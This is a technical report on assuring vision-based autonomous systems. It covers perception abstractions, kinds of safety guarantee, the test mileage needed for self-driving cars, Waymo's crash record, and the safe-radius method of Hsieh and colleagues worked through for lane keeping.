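# Safety guarantees, intelligibility and model precision in the assurance of autonomous systems

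## What has to be assured, and the three qualities that compete

In safety engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long assured flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and aircraft that taxi without a pilot, are harder to assure, largely because of how they perceive their surroundings. A camera takes a picture, a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples) turns the picture into a few numbers, and the machine uses those numbers to steer. The camera and the network are together too complex to analyse directly, so engineers usually analyse a simpler model of them instead. They want a strong safety guarantee from the analysis, a model that people can understand, and a model close to the real system, but improving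 one of these tends to weaken another.

Testing alone cannot supply the confidence because it would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the standard for airliners, which allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a given time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testing to the airliner standard would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies tested in parallel would need more than a century. A feasible amount of testing provides much more confidence in conventional systems because their designers understand them almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine-learned components. Using a model that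 people can analyse is one way to recover part of that understanding.

### The closed loop

Lane keeping by camera is a convenient example, and the notation below comes from Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, who studied it on a small electric car. At any moment the car has a state x, which is its position on the road and the direction it points in. The sensor s produces an image from that state. The image also depends on the environment e: the light, the road surface, the kind of lane marking. The neural network h reduces the image to a percept, here the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. From the percept the controller g computes an action, the steering angle. The dynamics f, which describe how the car moves, give the state one time step later, and the camera takes its next picture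 from there. In one line, with t counting the steps:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e))))

Engineers can write down f and g. They have h as code, but it has far too many parameters to reason through. Nobody can write down s, which would take a formula for how every road looks in every light. Hsieh and colleagues hold e constant during a run. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe the same loop but draw a new e at each step from an unknown probability distribution, which suits glare or flicker better. Either way, someone has to state the range of e for which the safety claim holds. That range is part of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue more generally that an assurance argument is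 useful only in its intended context.

An example shows why the loop has to be analysed as one system. The electric car travels at 2.8 metres per second, and its controller acts every tenth of a second. Suppose the car is half a metre left of centre, pointing straight along the lane. If the network reports this position correctly, the controller steers about 4.6 degrees to the right, and the car ends the step 2.2 centimetres nearer the centre. If the network gets the distance right but the side wrong, the controller steers 4.6 degrees to the left, and the car ends the step 2.2 centimetres further out. One such error hardly matters when the lane edge is two metres from the centre. But if the network gets the side wrong in every frame, each step outward is larger than the last, because the controller responds to a growing distance. The car leaves its lane in a little over three seconds, even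 though the network reports the heading correctly throughout.

So the network's average per-image accuracy is not enough to establish whether the car is safe. It matters which states the errors occur in, which way they push the car and how long they last. But Hsieh and colleagues expect an analysis of the whole loop to tolerate occasional misclassifications, because physical motion is smooth.

### Why the requirement belongs to the car and not to the picture

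In a straight lane of width W, the requirement "stay in the lane" means that the car must never enter the unsafe set U. This set contains every state in which |y| > W/2, where y is the car's sideways distance from the centre of the lane.

The natural requirement for the network is that, for every image of a lane, its output is close to the true position in that lane. This requirement needs a definition of "image of a lane". The network in the electric car takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, so each image is a list of 393,216 numbers. Almost every possible list is meaningless noise, and no one knows how to mark off the lists that show lanes, including lanes in rain, at dusk or with worn paint. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) met the same obstacle with runway images of only 128 pixels in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The task is also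 circular, as *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains for pedestrians. A rule that could tell without error from the pixels whether a pedestrian was present, and where, would already have solved the problem for which the network was built.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that verification tools can now handle larger networks, but that safety properties remain hard to define on images. One property that can be stated in pixels is local robustness, which means that the output hardly changes if no pixel of a given image changes by more than a small amount. This property is useful, but it covers only images very close to the original, which excludes those with added skid marks or a change of light.

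Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system precisely and leave the learned component without an exact specification. They claimed that this is easier "in many if not most cases", which seems about right. Lane keeping on a straight road of known width is easy to specify, but Topcu and colleagues list the lack of unambiguous requirements for new kinds of autonomous system as a significant bottleneck for verification.

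### Abstraction, soundness and the substitution proof

An abstraction is a simpler model put in place of a component for the purpose of analysis. Here it replaces the camera and the network together. Call it M. For a given state and environment, M gives a set of percepts, and the analysis allows for every one of them. If the car is half a metre from the centre, M might allow any reported distance between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. The loop with M in it no longer has a single next state. It has a set of possible ones:

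x(t+1) ∈ { f(x(t), g(z)) : z ∈ M(x(t), e) }

M is sound if the percept that the real camera and network would produce always lies in the allowed set, that is, if h(s(x, e)) ∈ M(x, e) for every state x and every environment e in the stated range. Safety then carries over from the model to the car, and the proof is short:

1. By soundness, the real percept h(s(x, e)) is one of the percepts z in M(x, e).
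2. The real next state, f(x, g(h(s(x, e)))), is therefore one of the next states possible in the loop with M.
3. Repeating this from the same starting state, every run of the real loop is also a run of the loop with M, so if no run with M enters U, no real run does.

The implication holds in only one direction. If the analysis finds a run of the loop with M in which the car leaves the lane, the real car may or may not be able to follow that run, because M may allow percepts that the network never produces. Seshia and colleagues warned that a model that allows too much can produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice. Katz and colleagues analyse a taxiing aircraft over a grid of states, where any cell that passes is guaranteed safe with respect to their model, but a failure is inconclusive.

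The larger weakness is in line 1. Proving soundness would require knowing what the network outputs for every scene in the range, which nobody could specify. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the abstraction moves the difficulty to this point, and they offer statistical evidence there instead of a proof. Peper and colleagues define a weaker notion, the statistically sound abstraction. They build the model from recorded runs, and it must contain the true behaviour with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, over the random choice of those runs. The safety claim carries the same qualification and also assumes that the recordings came from the environment in which the system will operate.

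### Two extreme models, and three axes between them

Two extreme choices of M show that soundness alone is easy to achieve. Hsieh and colleagues use them to argue that the definition is too general to guide anyone.

At one end, M(x, e) contains only the percept that the real system produces. This M is sound and perfectly faithful, but it is just the camera and the network with all their parameters, so it explains nothing and is no easier to analyse than they are.

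At the other end, let M(x, e) contain every possible percept in every state. This M is also sound, and it is easy to understand because it means only that the network may output anything. But no useful guarantee follows from it. In the electric car, the allowed percepts include ones that hold the steering at its limit of about 35 degrees. A car that starts in the middle of its lane would then leave it in nine steps, less than a second. The analysis therefore cannot show that the car is safe, however good the real network is.

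Useful models lie in between, and Hsieh and colleagues proposed placing them on three axes, safety, intelligibility and precision, which "define a space for exploring different safety assurance methodologies". They sought a model M that meets three conditions: the loop with M must be safe with respect to U, human designers must be able to understand how M behaves, and M must be close to the real camera and network. They would have preferred to show directly that no run of the real system reaches U in any environment in the range, and set this problem as a weaker substitute.

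Safety, intelligibility and precision are not fully independent. In the problem statement, safety is a property of the loop with M, and software can check it. The result applies to the car only to the extent that M contains the real percepts, so even a perfect safety score is worth little if M matches them poorly. Intelligibility, unlike the other two, has no measure. Hsieh and colleagues build M from simple linear pieces and assume that people can read such a model, which is plausible for two-number percepts, but they did not test this on designers or auditors. They want intelligibility for much the same reason as Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue that assurance should explain why the system is correct as well as provide evidence that it is.

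### Two meanings of precision

Two neighbouring fields use "precision" for different things. In program analysis, a precise abstraction adds little behaviour beyond what the real program can do. This report calls that tightness. Hsieh and colleagues measure precision by running the real network on many test images and calculating the share of percepts that fall inside the set M allows. This report calls that share coverage.

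Suppose the car is 0.50 metres from the centre, and the network, given ten images of the road from that spot, reports distances between 0.44 and 0.63 metres, six of them within 0.05 of the truth. A model that allows an error of 0.05 metres has a coverage of 60 per cent. Widening the allowance to 0.15 metres raises coverage to 100 per cent. Widening it to a full metre leaves coverage at 100 per cent, but most of the allowed set then contains no real percepts, and the analysis must still account for all of it. Enlarging the set never lowers coverage, but every addition that matches no real percept reduces tightness, so a model that allows everything has perfect coverage and the worst possible tightness. Fidelity, in the full sense of closeness to the real system, requires both coverage and tightness.

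The safety requirement limits how large the set can be. A safe M has to exclude any percept that would make the controller steer the car out of the region the engineer is trying to prove it stays in. Hsieh and colleagues therefore look for the largest set that keeps the loop safe, then measure how much of the network's real output it covers. If the network sometimes produces one of the excluded percepts, no choice of M can be both sound and safe for that proof. The engineer then has to improve the network, make the controller more tolerant, narrow the operating conditions or find a different proof.

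Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading coverage as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled states and environments uniformly, but real driving does not encounter them uniformly. A percept outside the set also does not necessarily cause a crash, since the example of the wrong-sided frame showed that a single error may have little effect. But even at 99 per cent coverage, a loop that runs ten times a second produces a percept outside the set every ten seconds on average.

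### TaxiNet

Several of the methods for building and checking such models have been tried on the same experimental Boeing system, which steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway or runway. It was developed for an assured autonomy project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates two numbers from the image of a forward-facing camera on the right wing: the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line, in metres) and the heading error (in degrees). A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. On 11,108 test images, its average error was 1.185 in estimating cross-track error and 7.86 in estimating heading error. The safety limits were 8 metres from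 the centre line, beyond which the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and 35 degrees of heading error, beyond which it becomes hard to manoeuvre. Other groups use the name, or the same task, for different networks, so a result for one does not transfer to another. The network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), which steers a simulated Cessna at 5 metres per second, has three hidden layers and takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a third design on images of 240 by 320.

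In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of the system against a stricter requirement from Boeing, to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. They ran more than 4,000 simulated taxi runs of 30 seconds, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. If the aircraft started away from the centre line, it had ten seconds to reach it. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway altogether in 9.1 per cent. Dim early light, the aircraft's own shadow and a crossing runway each caused failures. When the team repeated the failing runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every one, which showed that the controller was adequate and the network's errors had caused the failures.

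## Choosing what kind of guarantee to claim

The substitution proof and the TaxiNet test runs support very different safety claims. If M is sound, the proof covers every run from every allowed starting state. The 4,000 simulated taxi runs give a pass rate for the conditions that Fremont and colleagues chose to simulate. Several other kinds of claim lie between these two, and they are easy to confuse because, for example, "safe with 99 per cent probability" and "99 per cent confident that it is safe" sound alike. Topcu and colleagues ask engineers to state unambiguously what an assurance result does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to a change of context. In practice this means writing down what the claim covers and what still holds if an assumption is false.

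### Five forms of claim

The strongest claim covers every case. Write X₀ for the set of allowed starting states and E for the environments in the ODD:

for every x(0) ∈ X₀ and every e ∈ E: x(t) ∉ U at every step t

In words, the car never leaves its lane, whichever allowed start and environment it gets. The claim doesn't depend on how likely each environment is, so it would hold even if an adversary chose the weather. But it assumes that the dynamics f describe the real car and that E includes the conditions the car will meet. If E omits wet roads, the claim gives no information about what the car would do on one, not even whether it would miss its lane by a centimetre or a metre. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider deterministic guarantees of this kind infeasible in practice because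 the environment is too uncertain. They also estimate that methods that compute approximate bounds can handle only about 10,000 hidden neurons, while real-world systems use networks with millions.

A conditional claim moves the difficult part into an assumption:

if h(s(x(t), e)) ∈ M(x(t), e) at every step t, then x(t) ∉ U at every step t

This guarantee covers runs in which every percept stays inside the set that M allows. If the network produces a percept outside that set, the guarantee remains true but no longer covers the rest of the run. It still covers the run up to that moment, because the car's present position depends only on earlier percepts. The electric car steers every tenth of a second, so the proof holds for one more tenth of a second after the last good percept. That is useful only if something on board can detect the bad percept, which is hard because M refers to the car's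 true position.

A probabilistic claim replaces the set of allowed percepts with a model that gives each percept a probability:

P( x(t) ∉ U for t = 0, 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − β

The probability ranges over the random events in the model, such as glare or a misread lane marking. The claim has to state the number of steps, T, because small risks accumulate. If an aircraft leaves the taxiway with probability 0.001 on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one excursion in 1,000 trips is 63 per cent. Small errors in the model's probabilities also weaken the guarantee quickly. If the model's probability for any event is off by at most η at each step, the real probability of safety can be as much as T × η below the stated bound. Over 300 steps, an error of a tenth of a percentage point per step could make that gap as large as 30 percentage points. An engineer who knows nothing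 more about the error cannot rule out this worst case.

The fourth form is the condition that Peper and colleagues place on a statistically sound abstraction, where the probability ranges over the data sets D that the engineer might have collected:

P( the model built from data D contains the true behaviour ) ≥ 1 − α

Once the data are collected, the model either contains the true behaviour or does not, so statisticians state a confidence, 1 − α, rather than a probability that this particular model is right. Peper and colleagues nest a probability guarantee inside a confidence guarantee, so that with confidence 1 − α the probability of safety is at least 1 − β. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one, also gives guarantees that depend on how the data were drawn.

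The sample sizes show how differently α and β behave. Suppose a tester draws n independent runs from the conditions of operation and sees no failure. If the true failure probability were β or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most (1 − β)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to α gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − β)

A tester needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 100 fails. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent takes 688 runs. Lowering the failure probability to one in 1,000, at the original 95 per cent confidence, takes 2,995. Because raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure probability, a claim with an impressive confidence figure may still allow a failure probability that nobody would accept. Both figures also depend on the conditions in which the runs were made. If the tester drove only on dry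 days, the 299 runs provide no evidence about driving in rain, and a higher confidence level does not change that.

The last form is an observed failure rate, k failures in n miles or hours. It describes the past without a model, assuming only that the counting was honest. Using it as a forecast also assumes that the same system will operate in the same conditions.

Bensalem and colleagues rank deterministic guarantees above probabilistic ones, and probabilistic above statistical. They still recommend the statistical form, P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, which means that the error probability is at most ε with confidence above 1 − δ. They argue that deterministic guarantees are out of reach and that practical methods for tight probabilistic ones are missing. The ranking correctly reflects the strength of the statements but not what they are about. An operator may learn less about the car from a deterministic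 claim about a poor model of the camera than from a modest statistical claim based on the car itself.

### Joining a proof to a sample

Most assurance arguments for vision-based control combine several of these forms. For lane keeping over 30 seconds, or 300 steps, a proof about the controller might establish that the car stays in its lane whenever all 300 percepts lie in the sets that M allows. Sampling might then show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most one run in 100 contains a percept outside those sets. Together, these results would show with 95 per cent confidence that the car stays in its lane with a probability of at least 99 per cent, in the conditions from which the runs came. Although the proof is certain and covers every state, the conclusion is statistical because it can be no stronger than the claim about perception.

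When a safety argument has two statistical links, its conclusion is weaker than either. Suppose the engineer also estimates tyre grip from data and shows, again with 95 per cent confidence, that at most one run in 100 has less grip than the proof assumed. Either estimate could be wrong, so the combined confidence falls to 90 per cent, and the bound on the failure probability rises to 2 per cent. Adding the chances of error and the bounds is safe whether or not the two problems tend to occur together.

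The unit of the perception claim also matters, because testers often sample images while the safety requirement concerns whole runs. By the same addition rule, keeping the chance of a bad percept below 1 per cent over 300 steps requires a chance below one in 30,000 per image. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 90,000 independent images with no bad percepts. Testing whole runs would take 299 runs, which is also about 90,000 images, and only the runs would have to be independent of one another. The proof therefore saves no sampling in this example, but it shows which percepts are dangerous and why, and it lets testers check perception on recorded images without putting a car at risk.

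Bensalem and colleagues propose their own chain of guarantees, based on a monitor that compares each input with inputs the network has handled before. One guarantee bounds the error within each region of familiar inputs, and another bounds how often future inputs will fall outside those regions. They leave deriving the combined guarantee to future work.

### Driving the real car

Testing the deployed car requires no model of perception. The camera, network, road and weather are all real, so fidelity is complete. But the test covers only the miles the car has driven, so it provides no universal guarantee. Anyone who uses a model-based method has to justify it against this baseline.

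Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how many miles such a test would need. They treated each mile as a trial that the car either passes or fails. If F is the probability of a failure in any one mile, the reliability is R = 1 − F, and n miles without failure establish that reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives the formula for clean runs again, with miles in place of runs:

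n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

They took the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as a benchmark. With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is almost exactly −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a higher rate for 2024, 1.20 per 100 million miles, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, which reduces the requirement to about 250 million miles.

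These figures are the most favourable because they assume no deaths during the test. A car twice as safe as the benchmark would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles in total.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far imperfect cars would have to drive. Their results are below, with the time the same fleet of 100 cars would need.

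| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

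The closer an autonomous car's performance is to that of human drivers, the longer it must be tested to show a difference. Detecting a death rate 5 per cent lower than human drivers' would take 215 billion miles of driving.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to several billion-mile estimates, including this one, because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little for the larger figures in the table, where the expected number of deaths is around 100. Where it does apply, the normal distribution can make the required mileage too low. For a car with 90 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, the simplest version of Kalra and Paddock's comparison formula, which allows only an even chance of detection, gives about 31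 million miles. Under the exact formula, that distance is far too short to demonstrate an improvement, even if no deaths occur.

Thomas (2016) raised a more serious problem in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the calculation: the test miles must have the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers' miles. The human benchmark is also uncertain and changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone, and called for simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies alongside it.

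### Why redundancy does not shorten the test

The difficulty is older than self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined software whose failure rate has to be below about one in ten million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years, of operation without failure, by the formula for clean runs. They found that reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and extrapolate the trend, also need impractical amounts of testing.

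The other approach is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If the programs fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, and modest tests of each program would support a very strong claim about the group. But that claim requires evidence of independence. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the required level. They claimed that nobody can measure such high reliability by testing, not that software this reliable cannot exist.

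The same argument applies to a car with two perception channels, such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Suppose each misses an obstacle with probability 1 in 10,000 during an hour of driving. If the misses were independent, the probability that both channels miss it would be 1 in 100 million. If just 1 per cent of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the lidar, such as dense fog, that probability is at least 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. Bensalem and colleagues similarly consider an average error rate for the network sufficient only if its failures do not correlate with those of other components. Otherwise they recommend a claim about the particular input the network is processing.

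### What a driverless fleet has recorded

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost the 275 million miles in the calculation, but it does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo's published crash rates combine deaths with serious injuries, so the number of deaths used in the formula cannot be taken from them. A national death rate is also a poor benchmark for streets in five urban areas, and Waymo advises against using one. Finally, the formula applies to a single system with a constant failure rate, while Waymo approves successive software releases.

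The record is more informative about harms that occur more often. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises an independent analysis published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The analysis compares about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with all human driving in the same places and period, about 222 billion miles. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes of a kind usually reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was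 small.

Waymo's count of 64 crashes depends on judgement. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor contacts to the federal government, so the IIHS researchers read the reports and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes that all companies reported on public roads with the automation engaged. Errors in that judgement probably do not explain Waymo's lower count. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly discard some 140 Waymo crashes to account for the difference. Human drivers also fail to report about half of their crashes, which if anything makes the human record look better than it is.

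Waymo's own figures cover more miles but come from the company under assessment. Up to June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark is adjusted upward for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reported reduction of 95 per cent amounts to three crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. The exact rate is uncertain with so few crashes, but even the upper end of a 95 per cent interval, about nine crashes, is far below 58. The most recent peer-reviewed analysis that Waymo lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by its own staff. It covered 56.7 million miles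 and compared eleven types of crash with police-reported human crashes.

All these comparisons use an average over all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. None shows that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new vehicle, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. The figures also don't cover snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The mix of roads matters even within one city. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that began in areas with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After its commercial launch it drove mostly in denser areas, where the estimated human rate was more than 30 per cent above the average, so a crash rate from the first period would have poorly predicted the rate in the second.

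Other companies' records cannot support even this much, because the federal order requires them to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

For more frequent harms, then, this record has provided evidence of safety sooner than Kalra and Paddock expected, partly because the fleet is much larger than the 100 cars they assumed and the improvement much larger than their 20 per cent. Their central point still stands, because the miles were driven after release. Waymo uses the record to check release decisions it has already made. It bases each of those decisions on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. A developer with a new system, or an existing one in a new city, has to decide without such a record.

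### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation lets engineers look for failures instead of waiting for them. Falsification is a search for a single run that violates the safety requirement. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues published one tool for this, VerifAI, in 2019, and Fremont's team used it on TaxiNet. The engineer lists the conditions that may vary, such as time of day, cloud cover and starting position, with a range for each. A sampler picks one combination, and a simulator runs the whole closed loop with it. A monitor then scores the run against the requirement. For lane keeping, the score could be the smallest value of W/2 − |y(t)| during the run. A positive score means the car stayed in its lane with at least that much room to spare, and a negative score means it left the lane. The sampler can use the scores to concentrate on combinations where the car came close to failing.

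Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, because a failure that requires a very unlikely sequence of events matters less. A learning algorithm chooses a disturbance at every step of a run. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for each unlikely disturbance, so over many runs it learns to cause failures with plausible disturbances. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to the small taxiing network, using slight changes to successive camera images as disturbances. The search found failures that required less unusual disturbances than the failures found by simpler search methods. It also revealed an understandable cause of the failures, which designers could fix.

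One failing run can disprove a universal claim about the simulated system, but passing runs cannot prove it, however many there are. Five conditions with ten settings each already make 100,000 combinations, and a failure may occupy a narrow band between two settings. Falsification is still the sensible first step because it takes little effort and can prevent a wasted attempt to prove a false claim. Bensalem and colleagues recommend formally verifying a network only after falsification and a check of its explanations against human perception have found no errors.

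When an adaptive search finds no failures, an engineer cannot get a statistical guarantee by putting the number of runs into the formula for clean runs. That formula requires independent runs drawn from the conditions of operation, and an adaptive search deliberately chooses its runs in another way. For the same reason, the share of runs that fail in a directed search does not estimate how often the system will fail in use. To estimate or bound that rate, the engineer has to draw a separate random sample from a stated distribution or correct for how the search chose its runs.

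Even then, the number describes only the simulator. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a network may respond differently to photo-realistic images and real ones, so some failures may occur only in simulation and others only on the road. To apply the result to the car, the engineer needs evidence that real and simulated images lead to similar percepts. That evidence also comes from samples, which adds further uncertainty.

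## Deriving a perception model from the safety requirement

A conditional guarantee requires a set of allowed percepts for every state of the car. Hsieh and colleagues use the network's recorded errors only to choose the centre of each set. They then make the set as large as the safety requirement permits, instead of sizing it to contain the recorded errors, so its size describes how much error the car can tolerate.

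### The algorithm

The construction starts from an ideal car that always knows its true position. The engineer needs an invariant for this car, meaning a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the car never leaves once inside. Hsieh and colleagues build theirs around a tracking error V, a number that is zero when the car is doing exactly what the controller wants and positive otherwise. If V never increases from one step to the next, a car that starts with a small error keeps a small error. Their main choice in 2021 was

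V(d, ψ) = |ψ + arctan(K × d / v)|

where d is the distance from the lane centre, ψ the heading error, v the speed, and K a constant that determines how strongly the controller reacts to distance. This is also the size of the steering angle that the controller would choose in that position, before it applies the steering limit. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide the states into cells. For the electric car, the cells cover positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre of a 4-metre lane and headings up to 15 degrees either way. The coarsest grid has 40 cells, each 30 centimetres by 6 degrees. Finer grids have 80 and 160.
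2. Fit a centre for each cell. Collect images with a known true percept z*, from a simulator or from a car with more accurate sensors, and run the network on them. Linear regression then finds the matrix A and the vector b for which A z* + b best predicts the network's output. If the network places the car ten centimetres too far left throughout a cell, b absorbs that bias.
3. Find the largest safe radius. An optimisation program searches all states in the cell for the percept closest to the centre that would make V increase. The radius r is slightly less than that distance, to allow for the program's own numerical error. If no percept can make V increase, r is infinite.
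4. Check the code. CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, takes the controller's code with a stand-in for the network that may return any allowed percept. It then checks that V does not increase whichever percept the stand-in returns.
5. Measure coverage in each cell on fresh images.

For a state x in a given cell, with true percept z*, the model is therefore

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r }

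M allows every percept within a distance r of the network's typical output. Step 3 excludes the unsafe percepts using formulas, but the car runs a program that can differ from them, so step 4 checks the code. For example, the controller's formula divides by the speed, while the code uses a library function that avoids dividing by zero.

For the longer journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues collected at least 300 images per cell. This gives 90 per cent confidence that a cell's true coverage is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured figure. That confidence applies to one cell at a time, and a bound for all 160 cells at once would have to allow about 11 points. The computation takes seven to ten seconds per cell.

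### One state worked through

The calculation below uses the constants from the two papers, though it appears in neither: a speed of 2.8 metres per second, a wheelbase of 1.75 metres, a time step of 0.1 seconds and K = 0.45. Suppose the car is 1 metre from the lane centre and points 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) away from it. Suppose also that the network has no bias here, so the centre of the allowed set is the true percept, (1, 0.1).

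With a correct percept, the controller steers back towards the centre by

0.1 + arctan(0.45 × 1 / 2.8) = 0.1 + 0.159 = 0.259 radians

which is also the present value of V. The car covers 0.28 metres in the step. Its new distance and heading error are

d′ = 1 − 0.28 × sin(0.259 − 0.1) = 0.956
ψ′ = 0.1 − (0.28 / 1.75) × sin(0.259) = 0.059

and the new tracking error is 0.059 + arctan(0.45 × 0.956 / 2.8) = 0.211. V has fallen from 0.259 to 0.211, so the ideal car obeys the rule with some room to spare.

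A wrong percept affects the next state only through the steering angle. Trying smaller angles in the same formulas shows that V stays at 0.259 if the car steers back by only 0.0215 radians, or 1.2 degrees. Any percept that produces less correction than this breaks the rule. Too much correction does no harm in this state, because V would still fall to 0.146 with the steering at its limit. The nearest unsafe percept is about (0.964, −0.132), so the safe radius is

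√(0.036² + 0.232²) ≈ 0.235

When the car is much closer to where it should be, 0.1 metres from the centre with a heading error of 0.01 radians, V falls from 0.026 to 0.021 with a correct percept. The safe radius is only about 0.024, so the network may misjudge the heading by at most 1.4 degrees, compared with 13.5 degrees before. The tolerance has shrunk tenfold along with the tracking error, because the rule requires the car's position to improve, or at least not get worse, however good it already is.

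The radius also mixes units, treating an error of 0.235 metres in distance as equal to an error of 0.235 radians in heading, although the controller reacts about six times more strongly to a radian than to a metre. In the first state, if the network reports the heading correctly, it can misjudge the distance by 1.49 metres before V increases, enough to place the car almost half a metre on the wrong side of the centre. The circular set allows only 0.235 metres, so it discards most of the tolerance for distance errors. Rescaling the distance before measuring the radius would recover much of it, and Hsieh and colleagues note that their method works with other norms and scalings.

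In a real cell the radius is smaller than in these examples, because one radius has to be safe for every state in the cell, including the worst one.

### Lane keeping and crop rows

Hsieh and colleagues tried the method on a simulated version of the electric car with LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network. The simulated roads had two, four or six lanes and were shown in daylight or at dawn. The researchers mapped coverage with distance from the centre on one axis and heading on the other.

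In the finest grid, several cells have coverage above 90 per cent, but a band of cells with almost none runs diagonally across the map and through its centre, where the car is in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. The tracking error causes this band, and a better network would not remove it. Suppose the car is 1 metre from the centre and points inward by 0.159 radians, which is exactly the controller's target angle at that position. V is therefore zero and the car drives straight on. One step later it is 4 centimetres closer to the centre, where the target angle is slightly smaller, and V has risen to 0.007. This increase breaks the rule even though perception was perfect and the car steered correctly, so no radius above zero is safe for a cell that contains such a state.

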